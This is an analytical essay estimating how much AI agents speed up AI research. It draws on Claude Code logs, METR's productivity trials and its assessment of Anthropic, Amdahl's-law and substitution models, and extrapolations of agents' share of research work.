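The classifier rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. Expertise here means knowing the subject of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert when asking for a script that reconciles accounts.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
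| Claude's actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 |
| Verified successes among sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% |

Part of this gap arises because experts bring different tasks. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and some other differences, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions. Four steps separate a novice from an expert, so by this estimate an expert gets about 1.4 times as many actions per prompt (1.09⁴), compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures. This estimate may be too low, because knowing which valuable tasks to attempt is part of expertise.

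A session counted as a "verified success" if the classifier classified the user's aim as achieved and found hard evidence, such as a passing test or an explicit confirmation. After similar adjustments, novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a working knowledge of the subject. Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified successes 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

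These results are partly circular. The expertise rating depends partly on what a user asks Claude to verify, and the success rating depends partly on whether tests pass. Someone who asks for tests could therefore score higher on both even if the finished program is no better. Anthropic makes a similar point about managers, who had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation but may just be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted. The share of troubled sessions that users abandoned without any code is less suspect. It was 19% for novices and 5–7% for everyone else.

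### An 80-hour diary

The Claude Code study counts decisions, which take very different amounts of time. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) records hours instead. An, a researcher at Drexel University, spent about 80 hours over ten days on a project in which AI systems extracted 1,071 mathematics questions from a US university entrance test, matched them to textbook passages, wrote new questions and graded both sets.

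An spent 8 hours (10%) framing the question and 10 hours acquiring and formatting data. Building and running the pipeline, the chain of programs that passed material from one step to the next, took 42 hours (52.5%). Designing the evaluation and doing the statistics took 12 hours, and quality control and interpretation took 8.

If agents had left An with only the objective and the review, An would have needed about 16 hours for framing and quality control, or 28 with evaluation design included. The other 52 hours went to the work in between, even though AI wrote the questions and most of the code. An had to test scripts, merge files, run the question-writing in segments and recover when tools failed. This is close to AL3 on Epoch AI's scale, since An had to join the pieces.

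This is one person's approximate record of one project, which involved a lot of awkward file conversion and which An did with tools from early 2026. Current agents might do much of the joining themselves, and a second project with the same pipeline would be quicker. But the record shows how the middle of a project can take up most of a researcher's time even when each step is automated.

An also estimates that a doctoral student would have needed about six months for a project of this scope, or roughly 1,040 hours at 40 hours a week. An's 80 hours would be a thirteenfold speed-up, but An made the estimate afterwards, without timing anyone. The estimate includes eight weeks for writing and reviewing the questions, which would have given a student nine minutes for each of the more than 2,100 that the AI systems wrote. A real student would surely have written fewer. The AI's questions also matched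 the originals on at most 12 of 24 quality criteria, so the student's project and An's would not have produced the same thing.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

To estimate how much time AI saved, a person has to imagine doing the same work without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR tested how well programmers can do this. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

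The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced it by 20%.

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. In August of that year, METR began a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although neither result was clearly different from zero.

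METR thought these estimates were probably too low. Some programmers had refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The tasks most likely to be missing were therefore the ones where AI helped most. As the tools improve, it gets harder to recruit people to work without them.

The original trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower on work they have just finished. Perhaps watching an agent work feels easier than typing, and people confuse less effort with less time. But the trial doesn't show that today's programmers overestimate AI's speedup by 39 percentage points, and we can't correct a survey by subtracting a fixed amount.

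OpenAI's figure of 1.9 comes from the same kind of judgement. Its respondents estimated a factor of 2.83 for research coding and 1.35 for research management. The ranking is plausible, but the second decimal place isn't reliable. The respondents had also applied for access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville said in 许's report that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

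Surveys inside AI companies have the same problem, and more may depend on the answers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR, which reviewed that part of the report in May, thought the survey was little evidence either way. It criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and said it was hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no".

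A small survey can miss a minority view. If 18% of a company's researchers thought a model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 15 would contain nobody who thought so about one time in twenty. With so few people, a single missing answer also matters. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

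#### A trial with social scientists

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by counting projects and papers. Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and let 400 randomly chosen participants use Claude Code for two months. At the six-month mark, this group had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but it hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

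Six months is short for a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications, or they may join a backlog like the one Google's scientists described. The trial measures the effect of offering people an agent, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one, because only 42% of those with free access used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

Anthropic also followed researchers who had already adopted coding agents by choice. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and an AI grader gave their work higher marks. Productive researchers may be the first to try new tools, which could explain the difference. The randomised trial has so far found no increase in finished papers among researchers given access to agents.

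### What applies to AI research

The uses that dominate these logs make up an unusually large part of AI research. In Anthropic's study of scientists, the tasks AI is best at took up about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions as of researchers' time. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions in Claude Code. AI researchers write code and run their experiments on computers, so their use of AI should look more like Claude Code's sessions than like that of the average scientist in the OpenAI study. The finding that reading and writing make up over half of use therefore probably doesn't apply to them. In OpenAI's research organisation, code was the largest category of delegated work in January.

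Time saved should be just as hard to judge in AI research as in other fields, because the difficulty comes from the question itself. The OpenAI employees who said how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents faced the same difficulty. They know the tools better than most academics do, but the programmers in METR's first trial were experts in their own projects and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

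Knowing the subject probably helps in AI research too, but it can't explain much of the variation between researchers at a leading laboratory. Nearly all of them would rate as intermediate or above, and success differed little among those levels.

The 70% and 20% shares of decisions are the hardest figures to generalize. Anthropic's study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person types instructions and Claude responds. It leaves out agents that run without anyone in the conversation, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity" even among its ordinary users. AI companies also run agents that start other agents. People presumably make a smaller share of decisions in such work, including planning decisions, but these logs can't show how much smaller.

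## Why a larger agent share need not speed up research equally

Agents can take over most of the hours in a research project without making it finish much sooner. People still have to do the remaining work, training runs take as long as before, and somebody has to check the extra results. Simple formulas from computing and economics show how large these effects could be. In November 2026, METR also published an outside estimate of how much faster one AI company is progressing.

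### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect, because a program contains steps that the processors can't share. The same arithmetic applies to research with agents. Suppose a project takes one unit of time when people do everything. Agents then take over a share p of the work and do it a times as fast. The people's part still takes 1 − p, the agents' part shrinks to p/a, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

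speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/a)

In the invented 100-hour project about the order of training texts, agents took over work that would take the researcher 62.5 hours, so p is 0.625. If the agents work ten times as fast as the researcher, their part takes 6.25 hours. The whole project then takes 43.75 hours, so it is 2.3 times faster. If they work infinitely fast, the researcher's own 37.5 hours remain, so the project is 2.7 times faster.

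This assumes that the agents' work takes none of the researcher's time. If specifying and checking that work adds 12.5 human hours, the project takes at least 50 hours, and the maximum speedup falls to a factor of 2.

| Agents' speed compared with a person | Speed-up with no supervision | Speed-up with 12.5 hours of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 2.6 | 2.0 |
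| No limit | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Once agents are ten times as fast as people, making them even faster barely speeds up this project. Giving them more of the work helps much more, and the more they already do, the more each additional hour helps. The first ten hours that agents take over can speed the project up by at most 11%. If they later also take over the ten hours of deciding, the maximum speedup without supervision rises from 2.7 times to 3.6 times, an increase of 36%. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this gives companies a growing incentive to hand over the last human steps, especially when a competitor might do so first.

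Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input has been cited as a sign that people are already the slow step. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast agent would make such a session 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8), while a person who answered twice as quickly would make it about 1.7 times as fast. But the waiting may not slow research much. A researcher who moves between five open sessions can be busy all day while each session waits 80% of the time. A session left open overnight also waits for hours without delaying anybody.

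That researcher's case also shows a limit of Amdahl's law, which describes how long one project takes. If she can start a second project while agents work on the first, the number of projects she finishes in a year depends mostly on how many hours of her own time each one takes, and hardly at all on the agents' speed. If each project takes 50 hours of her time instead of 100, she can finish twice as many, even with slow agents.

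Waiting for chips, by contrast, lowers the maximum speedup. If the training runs in the example add 60 hours during which nobody can do useful work on the project, it takes 160 hours without agents and 97.5 with infinitely fast agents and no supervision. The maximum speedup is then 1.6 times instead of 2.7.

### When researchers change what they do

Amdahl's law also assumes that the researcher does the same project with agents as she would without them. She would probably run more experiments, because each one would take less of her time. How much this helps depends on how well the extra experiments can make up for a shortage of something else, such as good ideas.

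Economists call two tasks complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like left and right shoes, and substitutes if more of one can replace the other. In research, trying ten orderings of the texts can partly substitute for knowing in advance which is best, but no number of extra runs can replace checking that the two groups of models trained on the same data.

The constant-elasticity production function covers both cases with one number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At zero the tasks are perfect complements, and higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, the speed-up is:

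speed-up = [p × a^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0, this is exactly Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, the formula itself breaks down because it divides by zero, but the values on either side approach a^p, a case known as Cobb-Douglas. Here are the results for the example project, with agents ten times as fast and no supervision:

| σ | Speed-up | Share of time on the delegated work afterwards |
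|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2.3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 35% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.2 | 63% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 94% |

The "speed-up" above the first row is a gain in the total value of research per hour. In the model, the researcher does a different project, with more experiments for each idea, and the result is worth 4.2 times as much, but she doesn't finish the original project 4.2 times sooner. Whether agents double her output or multiply it by six depends heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly.

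Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, found a partial way round this problem. Kwa started from Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code per person, and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that agents help with nothing else. If σ is 1, each researcher then gets 2.8 times as much done (the square root of 8). Other values of σ hardly change this result. If σ is 0.5, the eightfold rise implies that researchers now produce code 23 times as fast per hour but spend only 17% of their time on it, and they get 2.75 times as much done. If σ is 2, they produce code 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time on it, and they get 2.9 times as much done.

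The same data are hard to reconcile with the idea that code and other research work are strict complements, meaning that they have to grow in step. If that were true, and other work had been taking half of researchers' time, researchers could only double their output of code even if coding took no time at all. Anthropic's output of code grew eightfold, so either code can partly substitute for other work, or a lot of the new code contributes very little.

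Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Kwa uses a middle value of 1.8 and assumes that agents speed up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to about 2. Staff at METR also generate tools they would never have written by hand, such as a web interface for watching long agent runs. Writing code with agents can also be fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

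### Apples within the agents' reach

All these formulas treat research as work that agents do faster. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose that agents instead do a limited part of it very cheaply and then get stuck. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, slowly. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. If λ is the share of apples within its reach, the apples left on the tree are:

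apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples for that money. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose a training recipe has 100 possible improvements, of which agents can find the 60 easy ones but not the 40 hard ones. Agents that start from scratch will eventually leave only the 40 hard ones. If people work first and find half of each kind, 30 easy and 20 hard improvements remain. Agents can then find the 30 easy ones, but running them for longer won't find the last 20. The combined result is still better than people or agents would have achieved alone with the same spending, which explains how an agent can beat the best human result without being able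 to replace the people who achieved it.

The model also implies that if agents can find easy improvements at a tenth of what it costs people, a company should spend only on agents until they have found about 93% of the improvements they can reach, and then go back to paying people. After that, progress continues at the pace people would set on their own, so the agents have caused a jump in progress but no lasting acceleration. The next jump comes when a new AI model can find harder improvements.

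Cunningham and Shetty describe jumps in progress, whereas the usual assumption, that AI either multiplies researchers' output or adds artificial researchers as good as human ones, implies a lasting increase in the rate of progress. They acknowledge that the jumps might look like steady progress from outside, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents new things to improve.

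Some of the evidence comes from public attempts to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had an agent try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In a long-running contest on a similar problem, people invented an optimiser called Muon that cut training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models later adopted it. AI systems contributed two changes to the contest, which cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

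That comparison somewhat favours people, because Muon came in October 2024, when training still took half an hour, while the AI contributions came after dozens of records, when there was less left to find. Cunningham and Shetty also estimate inconsistently how far agents could advance a well-studied problem in March 2026, giving about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

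Newer models seem to get further, since Claude Fable 5 kept making progress for days in Prime Intellect's test on a closely related problem. But the test produced no fundamentally new methods, as the apple model would predict.

Agents that improve AI could also extend the reach of the next generation. In a second version of the model, the robot eats the apples and grows. The process sustains itself without people if the extra apples from one more unit of height add more than one unit of height to the next robot. For example, if an extra centimetre of height yields 50 apples and each apple adds 0.03 centimetres, the next robot gains 1.5 centimetres and growth accelerates. If that centimetre yields only 20 apples, the next robot gains 0.6 centimetres and growth slows to a stop. So the outcome depends on how many fairly simple improvements are left to find, which is very hard to know in advance.

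The model is heavily simplified, as its authors say. It leaves out the help that agents give to people, and it assumes that finding one improvement doesn't guide the search for the next. It also assumes that progress requires only thought, not chips to run experiments on.

### Whether computing power sets the limit

Agents can write ten experiments in the time a person takes to write one, but a company still needs chips to run them. If the chips are already fully in use, the other nine have to wait, or all ten have to be smaller.

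In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated whether research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that the two are substitutes. A second model, which accounts for the growing number of chips needed to run an experiment near the size of a leading model, suggested that they are complements. Ten years of data from four companies are too little to settle which model is right, and for most of that period agents did none of the work.

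A rough compromise comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, whose formula several of the people in this dispute use:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power keeps to its earlier trend and researchers get 2.8 times as much done, as in Kwa's simplest estimate, research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would have to get about 3.5 times as much done to double the speed of research. This helps explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's progress, even though Kwa estimates that AI had by then more than doubled what each researcher could do.

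But chips limit progress less if a company keeps buying more of them. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by this formula makes research 1.6 times as fast each year even if the researchers don't improve.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most direct attempt yet to measure the overall effect. Anthropic invited METR in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's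 systems or its unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

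The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied the method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR concluded that the rate was "around twice" the earlier one, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

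Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7 and that adding recent unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9. From the public models alone, one could still argue for a single large jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate before or after, much like Cunningham and Shetty's model. The internal models fit this pattern less well, though outsiders can't test them.

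The index measures only well-specified tasks. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at problems with checkable answers but no faster at choosing research questions, the index would still show a doubling.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress from 1 to 1.9 times its earlier level, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

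Readers can't check the reasons for most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their conclusions.

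METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, although its central estimate was just under 2 and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

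The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

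### What caused the acceleration

For overall progress to double, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of training methods. Suppose each normally provides half of the progress. If only methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If those count equally and only labour speeds up, researchers must work at nine times their old speed (3 × 3).

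Cotra's range for this is 4 to 9. The same steps give about 5 with the 1.6 calculated above in place of 2. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. That agreement is weak evidence, because people judge their own time savings badly and an estimate that can range from 4 to 10 could have agreed with many different answers.

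The estimate is also much higher than Kwa's 2.5. Kwa's figure is for the spring, and agents have improved since then. It also counts only their help with code. Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula to research progress as a whole, while Cotra first separates out the progress from larger training runs. That step greatly increases the labour needed for the same overall speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If researchers get twice as much done and their experiments get twice the computing power, research goes twice as fast by Greenblatt's formula, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% would give AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that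 its share is below half.

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer this, because a company can add chips for experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster. Whether the extra chips count as a separate cause is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic added them only because agents had made experiments so easy to write, then AI caused both parts of the increase. But the distinction matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether agents alone can keep speeding up research.

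Tadepalli's point about the chips for experiments also affects what the assessment shows about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that progress has doubled mainly through more effective labour, without faster growth in computing power, and that this rules out the strongest claims about compute as a limit. If Tadepalli is right, this argument is much weaker. Either way, Davidson thinks compute could become the limit somewhat later. For instance, agents might run out of methods they can discover on small models and need ever larger runs to find new ones.

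In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, a pseudonymous blogger responded to METR's assessment with another explanation, which gives agents a smaller role. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Agents were too weak then for anyone to credit them with the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same kind of training later.

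This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since. A better training method could raise the rate for a long time, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, or it could give a temporary boost, with agents keeping progress fast after it faded. METR believes that AI is now the main cause, but its reasons are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The public data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

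### Google DeepMind's report and a study of software releases

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

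People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That figure alone doesn't limit the speed-up very much, because a one-line correction and a week of joint work both count as human involvement. If the other 12% now took no human time and nothing else changed, coding would go only 1.14 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.88). But agents probably save time on the 88% as well. If they also halved the time people spend on those changes, coding would go 2.3 times as fast.

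On November 29 *The News International* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may describe different periods, since the laboratory released several models that autumn. Even if they describe the same period, they needn't conflict. If improvements get harder to find every year, a laboratory needs more research effort to keep up its pace, and agents could supply that effort while the index rises as steadily as before. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

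Software provides the clearest example of activity rising much more than results. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't keep pace either.

If 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, code behaves as if it provided about a quarter of what a release needs, compared with the half that Kwa assumed for research. If the figure for research were also a quarter, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would make researchers only about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is rough because the 180% increase in coding is the top of a range and may not correspond to the 30% increase in releases. A release also needs things that a research result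 doesn't, such as documentation and a reason for people to install it. And programmers may have put more into each release, which a count of releases would miss.

### How the results can all be true

The studies measured different stages of the process. Coding activity comes near the beginning, a release comes after people have chosen, tested and approved the code, and a capability index comes after a full cycle of research and training. If approval takes most of the time, an agent that triples the amount of code can be useful and still have little effect on releases.

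AI research may also turn extra code into results more easily than ordinary software development does. A company can score thousands of small changes to a training recipe and keep the ones that work, and there is little need for anyone to read the rest. A software team can't use this method to find out whether customers want a feature. Capability tests also contain many problems with checkable answers, and performance on these is the easiest to improve by trying many things.

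The laboratories differ too. Anthropic's agents may do more of the work, or Google DeepMind may have had less to gain from agents because a shortage of chips already limited its research. The two companies also use different indexes, and a speed-up of 1.4 times, the lower of METR's figures, might not have looked significant on Google's index. Nobody outside the companies has compared them using the same method.

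Research can speed up by more or less than a company's agent share suggests. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work. If those tasks had taken people no time and Claude had helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 1.35 times. METR's central estimate is higher, even after subtracting what METR attributes to other causes. Most of the gain would then have to come from work that people still direct closely, where agents do large parts of each task but the index doesn't count them as leading. If that work went twice as fast, research as a whole could be up to 2.7 times as fast with the same 26% agent share.

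## How fast the share could grow

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% by August, where "led" means that it did most of a task while a person supervised. If we extrapolate from these two figures, agents could lead nearly all of the work by early 2027, by the end of 2027, or never, depending on the curve we choose.

### Three curves through two points

These calculations take the February share as exactly 1%. The first curve assumes a constant growth rate. A 26-fold rise in six months means the share grew by a factor of about 1.72 a month (26^(1/6)), which would give 45% in September, 77% in October and 132% in November. A share can't exceed 100%, so the growth rate must have fallen by now.

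A straight-line projection instead adds the same number of percentage points each month, about 4.2 (25 points over six months). At that rate, the agents' share would take another 15.4 months to rise from 26% to 90%, reaching 90% at the end of November 2027.

The third curve is logistic, an S-shape that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. It assumes that the odds grow at a constant rate, where the odds are the share agents lead divided by the share they don't:

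odds = share / (1 − share)

Agents led 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, so the odds (their share divided by the rest) rose from 1/99, or 0.010, to 26/74, or 0.351. That is a 35-fold rise, or a factor of 1.81 a month. A 90% share means odds of 9, about 26 times the August value. If the odds kept growing at the same rate, agents would reach that share in five and a half months, around the start of February 2027.

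| Curve | November 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 132% | Impossible | Impossible | October 2026 |
| S-curve levelling off at 100% | 67% | 92% | Over 99% | About February 2027 |
| S-curve levelling off at 60% | 50% | 58% | 60% | Never |
| Straight line | 38.5% | 51% | 76% | End of November 2027 |

All four rows fit both points exactly, so we can't use the points to tell which row is right. The 60% ceiling is invented, but so is the usual 100% ceiling, which implies that agents will eventually lead every kind of task.

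The S-curve is also very sensitive to the February figure, which Anthropic gave only as "under 1%". If the true figure was 0.1%, the odds grew much faster and the S-curve would reach 90% in late November 2026. The same change moves the straight line's date by less than three weeks.

There is some reason to expect the share to follow an S-curve. If a few research tasks are very easy, a few are very hard and most are in between, steadily improving agents will take over slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. But "steadily" is hard to define. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale for AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. Progress that looks smooth on one measure could therefore show a jump or a plateau on another. Fitting the curve to more data would help to predict the measured share, but wouldn't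 show whether the agents were improving faster or slower.

A November figure would be enough to show whether the share is following the straight line or the steeper S-curve, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published one. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the August figure in mid-October, and Pistillo and colleagues still gave it in November.

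METR's assessment, which ran until the end of October, is the closest thing to a later measurement. According to Globaia's summary, AI was mainly helping researchers and couldn't yet make major advances in the core of model training by itself, although staff saw "signs of life". This finding is consistent with any of the curves, because agents can lead most tasks without making a major contribution alone.

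### From time horizons to a share of research

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has a much longer record. Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, the horizon will reach a working week of 40 hours in January 2027, a working month of 160 hours in late August 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in October 2028.

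These dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the present horizon. ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift each date by only about four months. With METR's older doubling time of seven months, horizons would reach a working month in May 2028 and a working year in mid-2030.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. A company can expand reinforcement learning quickly while that fraction is small, but after that it has to buy more chips. The November results show no slowdown so far, because a doubling time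 of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

But even with a horizon of a month, agents wouldn't necessarily do all research tasks shorter than a month. Their share would also depend on how researchers' hours divide between short and long tasks, how reliable an agent must be before people hand a task over, and how much of the work has no checkable answer or stays with people for other reasons.

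Suppose researchers spend 30% of their hours on one-hour tasks, 30% on eight-hour tasks and 40% on eighty-hour tasks. With METR's curve at its simplest setting (b = 1), the success rate on a task of t hours is h / (h + t), where h is the model's horizon in hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 96% of the one-hour tasks, 77% of the eight-hour tasks and 25% of the eighty-hour tasks, or 62% of the work weighted by hours. The table below shows how this result changes as the other conditions are added one at a time, and then shows the same calculation for a horizon ten times as long, which would be reached in a year on METR's trend.

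| Conditions | 27-hour horizon | 270-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate everything | 62% | 90% |
| They delegate only tasks that succeed at least 80% of the time | 29% | 59% |
| Half of those have no checkable answer, and people keep them | 14% | 30% |
| People also keep a fifth of the rest, such as approving large runs | 12% | 24% |

The conditions are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. A tenfold longer horizon only doubles the share in the last row, and no improvement on checkable tasks could raise that share past 40%, because people keep the other 60% for reasons that a longer horizon doesn't change. The shares in the last two rows could grow much faster if agents got good at tasks without checkable answers, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

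Models did worse at this kind of work in METR's November update. They designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Scoring arguments is quite different from choosing experiments, but both require judging quality without a right answer to compare with.

### Extrapolating OpenAI's completion rates

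One of these difficulties doesn't apply to OpenAI's records, because they cover tasks researchers actually delegated. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which agents succeeded without help rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

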